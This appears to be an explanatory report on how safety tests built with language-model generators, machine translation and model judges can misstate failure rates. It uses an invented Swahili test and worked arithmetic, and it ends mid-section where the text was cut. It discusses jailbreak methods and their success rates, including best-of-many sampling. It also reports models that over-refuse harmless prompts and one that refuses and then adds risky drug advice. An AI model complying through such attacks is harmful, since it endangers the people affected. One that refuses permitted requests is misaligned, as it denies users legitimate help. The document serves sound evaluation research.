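# Safety tests written by language models: how their errors reach the results, and how to validate them

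## Tests whose parts are written by a language model

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how the model behaves when someone asks it for dangerous help or gives it the chance to do damage. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, judges whether each reply is acceptable, and reports the share that are not. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, and other people rely on them when deciding whether to use it. At first, people did most of the writing and grading. Now a second language model often writes the prompts, translates them, plays the user, drafts the grading criteria or grades the replies, and in some tests models do all of these tasks.

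The model under test is the target model. The instrument is everything that turns its behaviour into a score: the prompts, any simulated surroundings, the marking criteria (the rubric) and the judge, a model that labels or scores the replies. A model-made part is any piece of the instrument that a language model or translation system produced. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for testing both models and judges, shows that a judge's score also depends on the judge's instructions, where the line between safe and unsafe falls in the reference labels, and how the evaluator treats disputed replies.

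### From prompt to published figure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published with the model in September, contains a typical example. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and 94.67% (±0.73 points) of the replies did not help with the requested harm. That share rose to 99.53% when the model was also given the standing instructions from Anthropic's consumer product.

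Turning a written policy into a percentage like that takes a good deal of work, including writing the requests, and a model can do any of it. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gave the whole job to software agents that run on language models. The agents started from two million harmful texts, of which models had generated 30.9%; the rest came from older test sets and websites. The agents then dropped every prompt that drew no harmful reply from any of a random set of models. This kind of selection affects the result as much as the writing does. The gap between the safest and least safe target models was 33 points with the filter and 13 without it.

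The same agents also translate each prompt into eight languages. For tests of long conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. A language model can also simulate the tools in tests of agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a command line. In the 2024 test ToolEmu, GPT-4 invents what each tool returns, so no real mailbox or server is involved.

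*SafeMind* (2025), a safety test for models that direct physical actions, uses language models to write the instruction, the situation and the expected actions that serve as marking criteria. People filter the results afterwards, but because the question and its answer key come from the same source, a misunderstanding in one is likely to recur in the other. Errors can also enter at the last stage, when a model judges the replies. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used a single small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge the replies on all ten safety benchmarks. A bias in that judge would affect all ten scores, so agreement among them is not evidence that the judge is unbiased.

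### Why evaluators use them, and how often

Using a language model to write parts of a test saves time and money. Zhu and colleagues produced 23,446 prompts in four days and estimate that comparable test sets take more than a month, though their pipeline needed some human attention because only about 60% of full runs succeeded. The saving is larger still for tests of agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that ToolEmu's imitation tools take about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for real tools in a sealed environment.

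With language models, evaluators can also cover languages and topics for which they have no writers, and quickly replace prompts when a test becomes outdated. Published prompts end up in training data, and new models soon score so well on old sets that the scores no longer distinguish between them. SafetyFlow can produce 5,000 replacement prompts in about a day.

How common the practice is depends on which part of a test one counts. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets. Language models wrote 21 of the 102 released since 2023 entirely. Of all 144 datasets, people wrote about half by hand, and 78.5% were in English only. One dataset covered 106 languages through automatic translation from English. The review stops in December 2024, as does the period covered by an often-repeated estimate that about 45% of safety benchmarks contain some model-written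 items.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a later and broader review not specific to safety, 29 experts read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks up to 2024. Models generated items in 31.2% of the papers and acted as judge in 17.1%. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found model judges in under 1% of text-generation papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, or about a third of those that used a judge, checked the judge against people. Human evaluation is often incompletely documented too. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that only around half of the papers it analysed included the raters' guidelines.

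Most safety tests of agents don't use a language model to decide the verdict. Of the 40 that Li and colleagues catalogued up to March 2026, 28 use fixed rules, such as checking whether a file still exists, and seven rely on a model judge alone. Only one uses imitation tools. Tests of chat models rely on language models much more. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and concluded that the "truth" behind the scores typically comes from an automated labeller or a model judge.

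### A running example and the basic terms

The running example is an invented test. An evaluator wanted to know how often a chat model helps with harmful requests in Swahili. People wrote 400 requests in English, and a generator, the model that writes test items, added 600 more in the same style. A translation system translated all 1,000 into Swahili. Another model turned a one-page policy into a rubric, and a judge used the rubric to assess the chat model's replies. The judge marked 125 replies unsafe, so the evaluator published a failure rate of 12.5%.

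Suppose careful Swahili-speaking reviewers would have found 100 unsafe replies if they had read every reply. The judge caught 80 of those and wrongly flagged 45 of the 900 safe replies.

| Term | Meaning | In the Swahili test |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The property the evaluator wants to measure | The tendency to comply with harmful requests in Swahili |
| Item | One test question, prompt or scenario | A request for help in forging a prescription |
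| Failure rate | The share of items on which the target model behaves unsafely (the "attack success rate" when the items are adversarial) | Truly 10%; by the judge's count 12.5% |
| Reliability | How little a score changes when the evaluator repeats the measurement | A second run gives 12.3% |
| Validity | How well evidence supports a stated interpretation and use of a score | Grounds for reading 12.5% as the risk to Swahili speakers and deciding on release by it |
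| Random error | Scatter that raises the score in one run and lowers it in another | A fresh draw of 1,000 similar items gives 11.6% |
| Systematic error | Error that pushes scores in one direction and does not shrink as the evaluator adds items | The judge keeps flagging refusals that repeat the harmful request |
| Sensitivity | The share of truly unsafe replies that the judge flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
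| Specificity | The share of truly safe replies that the judge passes | 855 of 900, or 95% |

Reliability is much easier to demonstrate than validity, and easy to mistake for it. A judge that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly reliable but not valid. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of model judges, warns that even reliability needs more than one number, because Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, can give a false sense of security unless the evaluator also checks the judge's consistency.

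Safety tests can also disagree because "safety" covers many things. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four agent-safety tests and compared the rankings. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, agreement was 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The tests covered three different kinds of risk, so the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of them is flawed, but a good score on one is poor evidence of how a model will score on the others.

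"False positive rate" has two meanings in this literature. Li and colleagues give ToolEmu a false positive rate of 31.2%, which is the share of its flags that were wrong. Human reviewers had confirmed the other 68.8% of the failures it identified. The term can also mean the share of safe behaviour that a test wrongly flags, which is one minus the specificity. The judge in the Swahili test looks poor or excellent depending on which rate the evaluator reports, because 45 of its 125 flags were wrong (36%), but it flagged only 45 of 900 safe cases (5%).

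### Why more items do not help

The share of replies that the judge flags has two sources, true catches and false flags. On average it is

0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%.

The number of items does not affect this sum, only the scatter around 12.5%. The typical size of that scatter (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the flagged share and n is the number of independent items. Ten times as many items would cut the scatter to about a third, but the gap of 2.5 points between 12.5% and the true 10% would stay the same. The typical total error is √(gap² + scatter²).

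| Items | Scatter (points) | 95% interval around 12.5% | Typical total error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 | 6.0% to 19.0% | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 10.5% to 14.5% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 11.9% to 13.1% | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 12.3% to 12.7% | 2.5 |

Only the smallest test has an interval that contains the true value. Beyond 1,000 items, adding more only narrows the interval around the wrong number. This is a particular problem for model-made tests, because their main attraction is that items are cheap to produce. Reporting the interval doesn't solve the problem, because it reflects random variation and not systematic error. Even that reporting is rare. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

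### False alarm and false assurance

A systematic error can make an acceptable model look unsafe, which is a false alarm, or make an unsafe model look acceptable, which is false assurance. Suppose the evaluator's limit for release is a failure rate of 12%. The Swahili model has a true rate of 10% but scores 12.5%, so it fails because of a false alarm. Suppose another model has a true rate of 15%, and its judge reads Swahili badly, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98%. The expected score is 0.60 × 15% + 0.02 × 85%, or 10.7%, so the model passes and the evaluator gets false assurance.

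The same judge can overstate or understate the failure rate, depending on how often the target model fails. The original judge, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, overstates every true failure rate below 20% and understates every rate above it. It reports a 5.75% failure rate for a model that truly fails 1% of the time, and 35% for one that fails 40% of the time. When the target model rarely fails, most of the reported failures may therefore be the judge's mistakes. Correction formulas reverse this calculation to estimate the true failure rate, but they need trustworthy estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

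They also correct only the judge's errors. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 Swahili translations lose the harmful meaning of the request, and the target model fails on 15% of the remaining 800. Even with a perfect judge, the test will record 120 failures, or 12%. The replies to the 200 garbled requests really are harmless, so checking the verdicts will not expose the problem.

False assurance is the more dangerous of the two because it can lead to the release of an unsafe model. It is also harder to notice, since a developer whose model fails has every reason to read the flagged replies, but few people read the ones that passed. Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 is an example of a developer examining flagged replies. The model scored almost two points below its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mostly because of its replies to requests about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then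 add practical detail, in one case how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades this test strictly to see more kinds of failure, and many of the flagged replies had actively discouraged drug use.

Strict grading of this sort tends to produce false alarms, so it supports a claim that the model is at least as safe as the figure indicates. It gives weaker support to the claim that Fable 5.1 is less safe than Opus 5, because the two models may differ in how often they add the kind of advice that strict grading penalises. If they do, the grading error does not cancel out in the comparison.

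## Stating the safety claim and tracing what it rests on

An evaluator should decide what they want to claim before building the test, because a figure can support one claim and not another. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME; current edition 2014), the main American reference work on testing, attaches validity to an interpretation and use of the scores, so no test is valid in itself. An evaluator can only show that one reading of the scores is sound for one purpose, and anyone who wants to read them differently has to make a new case.

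The 2014 edition predates today's language models, and NCME members surveyed about a revision wanted it to cover AI and automation (*Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, 2025). The basic demand still applies whether a person or a model wrote the items.

In the Swahili test, "a failure rate of 12.5%" is not yet a claim in this sense because it does not specify whose requests the figure covers, what counts as a failure or what should happen next. A complete version would be: "When Swahili speakers ask this chat model for help that our policy forbids, it gives that help about 12.5% of the time. Our limit is 12%, so we will not release the model in Swahili."

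### From replies to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane set out a practical way to examine such a claim in 1990. As *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* describes it, the evaluator writes down every inference that leads from the observed scores to the decision, then weighs the evidence for each. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for people who assess health professionals, give the chain four links:

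- Scoring takes the evaluator from a performance to a mark, here from a reply to a verdict.
- Generalisation leads from the marks on these items to the result on all the items the test could have contained.
- Extrapolation leads from the test to real life.
- Decision leads from the real-life result to an action.

The decision link is easy to overlook. A sound measurement can be a good basis for one decision but a poor basis for another, as Cook and Hatala illustrate with the PSA blood test. The test is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors had largely stopped recommending it for screening because PSA is often high in men without cancer, the test leads to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help. It remained useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

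| Inference | What the Swahili evaluator assumes | Model-made part that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The 125 flagged replies break the policy and the other 875 do not | The rubric, if it turns "do not help with forgery" into "do not mention forgery"; the judge, if it flags refusals that repeat the request |
| Generalisation | Another 1,000 forbidden requests would give about the same rate | The generator, if its 600 items repeat a few ideas and skip parts of the policy; the translation system, if some prompts lose their harmful meaning |
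| Extrapolation | The model treats real Swahili speakers as it treats the test prompts | The translation system, if it produces stiff Swahili that few people would type |
| Decision | A rate above 12% is a good reason to hold the model back | The rubric, if it gives a trivial lapse the same weight as a dangerous one |

A perfect judge would repair only part of the first row.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies Kane's method to machine-learning benchmarks. It lists three conditions that together justify generalisation: the items are independent of the models under test, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. A language model can easily write enough items, but using them puts the other two conditions in doubt. SafetyFlow's filter, for example, chose items by how models had replied to them. Six hundred requests that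 a generator wrote "in the same style" are also unlikely to be independent draws from what people ask. If the evidence for a condition is weak, the paper advises the evaluator to narrow the claim and examine it again.

### Five kinds of evidence and two threats

The 2014 *Standards* group the evidence for an interpretation into five kinds. In the Swahili test they might look like this:

- Test content: Swahili-speaking specialists sort the 1,000 prompts by policy rule and count those that no longer ask for anything harmful.
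- Response processes: the evaluator checks whether the target model refuses because it recognises the harm or because it cannot follow the Swahili, and whether the judge really applies the rubric.
- Internal structure: the evaluator checks whether the results on different items go together in the way the claim implies. If the claim treats refusal as one tendency, a model that refuses fraud requests should usually refuse comparable requests about drugs.
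- Relations to other variables: the evaluator compares the score with another measure of the same thing, such as a smaller test that Swahili speakers wrote and graded.
- Consequences: the evaluator looks at what happens when people act on the score. A harmful consequence counts against the interpretation only if it results from a fault in the score. Keeping a useful model from Swahili speakers because of a false alarm would be such a case.

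Cook and Hatala note that this list gives little help in deciding which evidence to collect first. Kane's chain helps with that decision because it shows where the argument is weakest. For example, an evaluator who runs the judge five times and gets the same verdicts has evidence about the scoring but none about the translations.

Samuel Messick, the psychologist whose work the five kinds of evidence come from, described two threats to any interpretation of a test score. The test may leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation), as when a generator never writes about self-harm. The score may also partly reflect something else (construct-irrelevant variance), as when a judge flags long replies more often than short ones.

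These errors can partly cancel, which makes them harder to notice. Suppose another chat model fails on 30% of self-harm requests, which make up a fifth of the requests the policy forbids, and on 5% of the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. If the test contains no self-harm requests, the true failure rate on its items is only 5%, and the original judge will flag 0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75% of responses. That is close to 10%, but more than half of the flags are false, and the test omits the self-harm requests on which the model fails most often.

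### A weak claim: model A fails more often than model B

"Model A fails more often than model B on these items" is a weak claim that needs only the scoring inference, because it doesn't concern other items, real users or release. But evaluators usually go on to conclude that B is safer, or that one attack method works better than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates often fail to support such conclusions.

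They require that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and that each rate measure its quantity accurately. To check coherence, the evaluator has to specify what counts as a success, which harmful goals the test samples, and what the attacker can do, including the number of attempts.

The number of attempts alone can produce a large difference in success rates. Huang and colleagues compared their attack, which varies the settings that control how a model picks its words, with an older one that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and the old one on 31%. But the new attack sampled 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the old one used a single reply. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in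 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models and counted single tries. The success rate stayed near 20% at almost every setting. They also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with randomness set high, and 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of 17 specialised attacks on that model, although with a different judge. These models are old, but the same arithmetic applies to any model whose replies vary.

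Even when two rates are comparable in principle, the test items may not suit the purpose. Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the prompts were about political activities, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of them, possibly for seven, and not at all for two. A success rate above 80% on those ten prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

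The judge can also make equally safe models appear to differ in safety. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system's replies, and 90% and 70% on the second's, so the judge misses more failures on the first and wrongly flags more safe replies on the second.

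The same thing could happen in Swahili. Suppose models A and B both truly fail on 10% of the items, but B often repeats the request before refusing, so the judge's specificity on B's replies is 90% instead of 95%. A's measured failure rate is then 12.5%, while B's is 0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 17%. For this reason, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure the judge's errors separately for each target model and each type of attack. They exempt red-teaming that only aims to find failures, since one harmful reply proves that a model can produce one.

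### A strong claim: model A is safe to deploy in Swahili

To claim that a model is safe to deploy in Swahili, an evaluator needs all four inferences and a definition of "safe". Evidence from an English version of the test will not be enough. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* explains more generally that validity evidence does not "travel" with a test to a new population or use. Evidence that supports using an exam to decide whether medical students pass a paediatrics course would not justify using it to license doctors. Psychologists have separate guidelines for adapting a test to another language.

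A failure rate per harmful request also leaves out how often people make such requests. Yu and colleagues multiply the failure rate by that frequency. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused similar shares of a benchmark's prompts for sexual content (81%) and about violence and extremism (85%). But sexual content appeared in 5.93% of a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and violence or extremism in 0.79%. The estimated rate of harmful replies was therefore almost ten times as high for sexual content (1.15%) as for violence and extremism (0.12%). The estimate is rough because it assumes that the model handles real requests as it handles the benchmark's, and because the collection is not a representative sample of users.

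If one in 1,000 messages to the Swahili model is a harmful request and the model's true failure rate is 10%, ten million messages would lead to about 1,000 harmful replies. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful the replies are. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Some use severity labels that a language model assigned, so the decision about what is acceptable depends partly on a model's output.

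Evidence often supports a low-stakes use of a test well before it supports a high-stakes one. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* uses Kane's four inferences to evaluate a checklist for setting up a surgical robot. Independent raters agreed on the marks, and the evidence partly supported a link between the marks and real practice. This justified using the checklist for feedback during training, but not for accreditation.

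### How existing benchmarks measure up

Bean and colleagues looked for evidence of this kind in language-model benchmarks. A keyword search reduced 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then narrowed the set to 522, and the 29 experts read those and kept 445. The team tested the model's screening against human decisions on 50 papers. It scored 84% on F1, which combines the share of relevant papers it found with the share of its choices that were relevant.

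Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were for contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, though the experts accepted fairly light evidence, including an argument that the design better captures what users want. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

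Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks and found gaps that match Messick's first threat. Of these benchmarks, 81% test only for known risks that the designers specified in advance, and 68% use single-turn exchanges, although many people use chat models in long conversations. Only 38% base their definitions on an established framework, regulation or social standard. They describe their counts as indicative trends. These gaps weaken strong claims the most. A comparison of two models on a fixed set of single prompts can still be sound if nobody reads it as a comparison of their general safety.

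Missing evidence does not prove that a benchmark's scores are misleading. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested one interpretation directly in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They started with four datasets that appear to measure whether models decline harmful requests, all from the Stanford leaderboard HELM Safety. On three, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, too high to tell the models apart. On the fourth, a widely used set of harmful requests called HarmBench, the average was 67%.

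If HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse, that tendency should explain which models pass which items. Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty and each test-taker's level of the trait being measured. They fitted these to most of the results for 81 language models on 398 items and predicted the rest. The best statistical model with one tendency had a log-loss of 0.322, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72%. A statistical model with three separate tendencies, for direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text, had a log-loss of 0.258, or a probability of about 77%.

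The copyright items are the clearest misfit. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising harm. Without those items, two tendencies still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). There is therefore strong evidence that HarmBench mixes different properties, but weaker evidence that direct and contextual requests measure different things.

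The mixture also affects comparisons between developers. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of similar overall refusal and found 13 items on which the two groups still differed. Psychometricians use the term differential item functioning when an item is harder for one group than for another at the same overall level. When the team matched the models within each type of request, only one item still showed a difference. This fits the idea that the single score created most of the differences, but the finer matching may also have hidden some real ones.

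All of these results depend on two model judges. An item counted as a pass only if both judges gave the reply full marks, and Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original classifier. The same pattern could appear if the judges graded copyright replies by a different standard from other replies. The audit shows that this score does not isolate one property, but it cannot show how much of the pattern comes from the target models and how much from the judges. Even finding a single tendency would not have shown that the score measures the intended property. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of capability tests appeared to be a stand-in for model size.

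### How much validation a fast-moving test needs

*The interpretation-use argument* acknowledges that critics have called Kane's approach impractical. This objection is especially strong for safety tests. A medical school can use an exam for years, but a safety evaluator may have to test a new model shortly before release and replace the prompts soon afterwards. A full validation study of each version could be out of date by the time it is finished.

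The usual reply is that the effort should depend on the stakes. *The interpretation-use argument* defends the approach as flexible enough for both simple and complex assessments, and Cook and Hatala reserve the highest standards of evidence for the riskiest decisions. They also advise evaluators to list their assumptions and test the most doubtful ones first. A developer who uses the Swahili score only to choose which replies to read needs little validation, but every link needs support if the score will decide a release.

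Some of the most useful checks take little work. If 20% of the Swahili translations had lost their harmful meaning, a bilingual reviewer who read 14 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁴). The reviewer would have to read about 300 for a similar chance of finding a fault that affects only 1% of prompts. More precise claims therefore need more checking. An evaluator whose model scores far from the limit can tolerate errors that would matter if the model scored 12.5% against a limit of 12%.

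Other checks need no new data. Stewart and colleagues point out that anyone can run their analysis on a benchmark that publishes results for each item. But the analysis needs results from many models, so an evaluator with a new private test and a single target model can't use it. Yu and colleagues rate each step in their checklist as low, medium or high effort, and concede that its demands could widen the gap between rich and poor research groups.

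Scaling the effort to the stakes does not fully solve the problem, because high-stakes release decisions may have to be made quickly. An evaluator who cannot check the translations before the deadline can still report how many replies the judge flagged on these 1,000 prompts, but does not yet have grounds to call that figure the risk to Swahili speakers.

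## Translating test prompts by machine

Multilingual safety tests often begin as English prompts because machine translation is cheap. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) estimates that GPT-5-mini could translate 2,113 test items into 11 languages for about $97. But a fluent translation can change what a prompt requests, and readers can't detect the change from the scores.

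### Which way a translation error moves the score

In the simplest case, translation removes a request's harmful intent. Suppose "How do I forge a prescription?" becomes "How do I fill in a prescription?" in Swahili. The model gives a harmless answer. Whether that answer lowers or raises the failure rate depends on the scoring rule.

Suppose, as before, that 200 of the 1,000 Swahili translations lost their harmful meaning and the model fails on 15% of the other 800, or 120 requests. Suppose also that it refuses the remaining 680 and answers all 200 garbled requests helpfully.

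| Scoring rule | Failures counted | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the 200 garbled requests first | 120 of 800 | 15% |
| Count replies that give harmful help | 120 of 1,000 | 12% |
| Compare each reply with the English original, and mistake a quarter of the 200 harmless replies for harmful help | 170 of 1,000 | 17% |
| Count every reply that is not a refusal | 320 of 1,000 | 32% |

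The same 200 errors can lower the measured failure rate by a fifth or more than double it. Published studies use both scoring rules that can inflate it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) counted every reply that was not a refusal as a successful attack. Al Sahili and colleagues had their judge compare each reply with the English original, not the text the target model received.

Other changes are harder to predict. The next table assumes that the judge counts only replies that give harmful help.

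| Change | Example | Likely effect on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or softened intent | "Forge" becomes "fill in" | Falls, because the harmless reply counts as safe |
| Intensified intent | "Scare my neighbour" becomes "attack my neighbour" | Falls, because the model refuses more readily |
| Changed unit, number or name | A dangerous drug becomes a harmless one | Falls if the detail carried the harm; otherwise changes little |
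| Shift of register | Slang becomes formal language | Either way: plain words make the harm easier to recognise, but a formal tone can sound professional |
| Unnatural phrasing | A word-for-word rendering that few people would type | Rises if the model misses the harm but can still help; falls if it cannot follow the request |
| Text left in English | The translator returns the original | Falls if the model is safer in English |
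| Error carried over from the source | A wrong word in the English reappears in Swahili | Similar in both languages, unless the translator corrects the error in one of them |

Lost intent probably affects some topics more than others. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues found in *Lost in Translation?* (2026) that some kinds of harm survive translation almost intact while others disappear. A translated test can therefore cover less of the policy than its English source, even with the same number of prompts.

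The evidence on unnatural phrasing is mixed. Ifebi and colleagues translated prompts into another language, back into English, and then into the other language again. In several languages with a moderate amount of training data, models refused these prompts less often than prompts translated once. Some of the resulting increase in failures may come from requests that had become harmless, since the scoring rule counted every answer to them as a failure.

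When a model doesn't understand a prompt, the effect is the opposite. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and several African languages, and labelled replies "deflected" if they were neither harmful nor refusals. Harmful replies were almost as common in English (15.8%) as in the African languages (17.2%). But refusals fell from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages, and deflected replies rose from 6.1% to 20.1%, often because the model had apparently not understood the prompt. Human translators had corrected these prompts, so the cause is more likely to be the models' weak grasp of the languages than bad translation. A test with only two labels, harmful and safe, would have counted all the deflected replies as safe.

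That kind of safety may not last. On one set of Amharic prompts, deflected replies fell from 50.2% with Grok-3 to 27.4% with the newer Grok-4.3, while harmful replies rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Akinode and colleagues suggest that a model that understands more requests may also comply with more of them.

### How much errors cost in tests of knowledge and reasoning

The most detailed measurements come from capability tests. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied five well-known English tests translated by DeepL, a commercial system. They sampled 25 complete test items in each of nine European languages, 225 in all. One professional per language marked every faulty stretch of text, classified it as an error of meaning or of style, and rated it major or minor. Four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini,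 Llama 4 and Mistral Large) did the same, as did xCOMET-XXL, a system built to find translation errors.

Many of the errors would be easy to miss in fluent text. The Romanian translation of a maths problem changed pounds of nuts to kilograms but kept the same price. A French history question put the years 600 to 1450 before the Christian era. In a Slovenian question about morality, two different answer options became identical, so the question no longer worked. Some errors were already in the English source. One item said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeated the mistake.

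To see how such errors affect scores, Thellmann and colleagues analyzed eight target models' answers to a separate set of 651 translated items from three of the tests. For these items, the language models marked the errors without professionals. The researchers controlled for the language, the test, the target model, faults in the English source, and whether the target model had solved the item in English.

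A target model was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained at least one marked error, depending on which of the four annotators had marked it. Among items the model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. GPT-5.2 marked an error in 63% of cases, and the drop in those cases was 6.8 points. If the errors caused that drop, they lowered the average score by roughly 0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points. But text that is hard to translate may also be hard to answer for other reasons, although looking only at items solved in English removes some of that difficulty.

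Thellmann and colleagues predicted the scores of the eight target models without translation errors and found that the ranking barely changed, with a correlation above 0.99 between the two rankings. But their statistical model gives an error the same effect on every target model, so it would produce a nearly unchanged ranking almost automatically. The result is therefore weak evidence that translation errors affect all models equally.

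### What carries over to refusal tests

The frequency of errors matters for safety tests because they use the same kinds of translation system. If a commercial system makes errors in most items in well-supported European languages, an evaluator has no reason to assume that Swahili translations will be free of them.

The size of the drop doesn't carry over to safety tests. One wrong number can make a maths problem unsolvable, but a model can refuse to explain how to make a poison whether the recipe is in pounds or kilograms. Many small errors will therefore not affect refusal, though a single wrong verb can remove the reason to refuse. The direction doesn't carry over either, because translation errors nearly always lower a capability score but can raise or lower a failure rate.

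Safety rankings may also change when prompts are translated. Al Sahili and colleagues gave two models the same translated prompts from XSTest, a test that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 7B's refusals of unsafe requests fell by only about six points, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. The differences reflect the languages as well as any translation errors, but they show that two models can respond to the same translated text in opposite ways.

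### Four ways to produce the prompts

Machine translation alone is the cheapest option, and it lets the evaluator compare replies to the same request in two languages. It suits a first search for problems. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, translated 100 prompts into five languages, tested a model on them and classified its replies on a single laptop in about two hours. As in red-teaming, a clearly harmful reply is evidence of a problem even if half the prompts are clumsily translated, but finding no harmful replies is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

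In post-editing, a native speaker corrects the machine's draft. This keeps the match with English and removes most of the errors in the table above, although an editor who starts from a stiff sentence may leave it stiff. Akinode and colleagues paid $0.50 per prompt for translation and post-editing, so 1,000 Swahili prompts would cost about $500 at that rate. They also used software to score the drafts, so that editors could start with the worst. Post-editing is usually the best value of the four options for a claim that compares languages.

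Rewriting prompts to fit the local culture changes more than translating them does. In one of Akinode and colleagues' prompts, a general request about cheating in exams became a question about how schools cheat in two named Ugandan exams. GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies to none of the 100 directly translated Swahili prompts and to 11 of the 100 rewritten ones. The researchers conclude that tests based only on translation underestimate the risk. But rewriting also raised the rate of harmful replies in English, from 1% to 7%, so the new content, not Swahili, explains much of the increase. An evaluator who rewrites prompts should therefore test the rewritten English versions too.

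The fourth choice is to have local people write the prompts, which gives the best chance of covering requests that no English author would think of. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), which builds prompts from real fact-checks, notes that even professional translators can struggle to imitate disinformation, because doing so requires knowledge of the culture and social media. Gaikwad adds that translation loses slang, local euphemisms, and political and religious references. If real users hide a request behind a euphemism and the test uses the plain word, the test will make the model look safer than it is.

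Akinode and colleagues' 343 locally written prompts are only partly native-language prompts, since people in Nigeria wrote them in English and translators then adapted them. The researchers also dropped prompts that GPT-5.2 refused too easily, which raises failure rates, especially for GPT-5.2. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), native speakers drew more harmful replies than machine-translated prompts did, but they could also adapt to the model's replies.

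Locally written prompts have no English version, so evaluators cannot use them to compare a model's safety across languages. But the claim in the Swahili test is about what happens when Swahili speakers ask for forbidden help, so the test needs at least some local prompts. An evaluator could post-edit the 1,000 translations, add 100 or 200 local prompts, and score the two sets separately.

### How three studies checked their translations

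Three safety studies from August to October 2026 show how much the checks vary.

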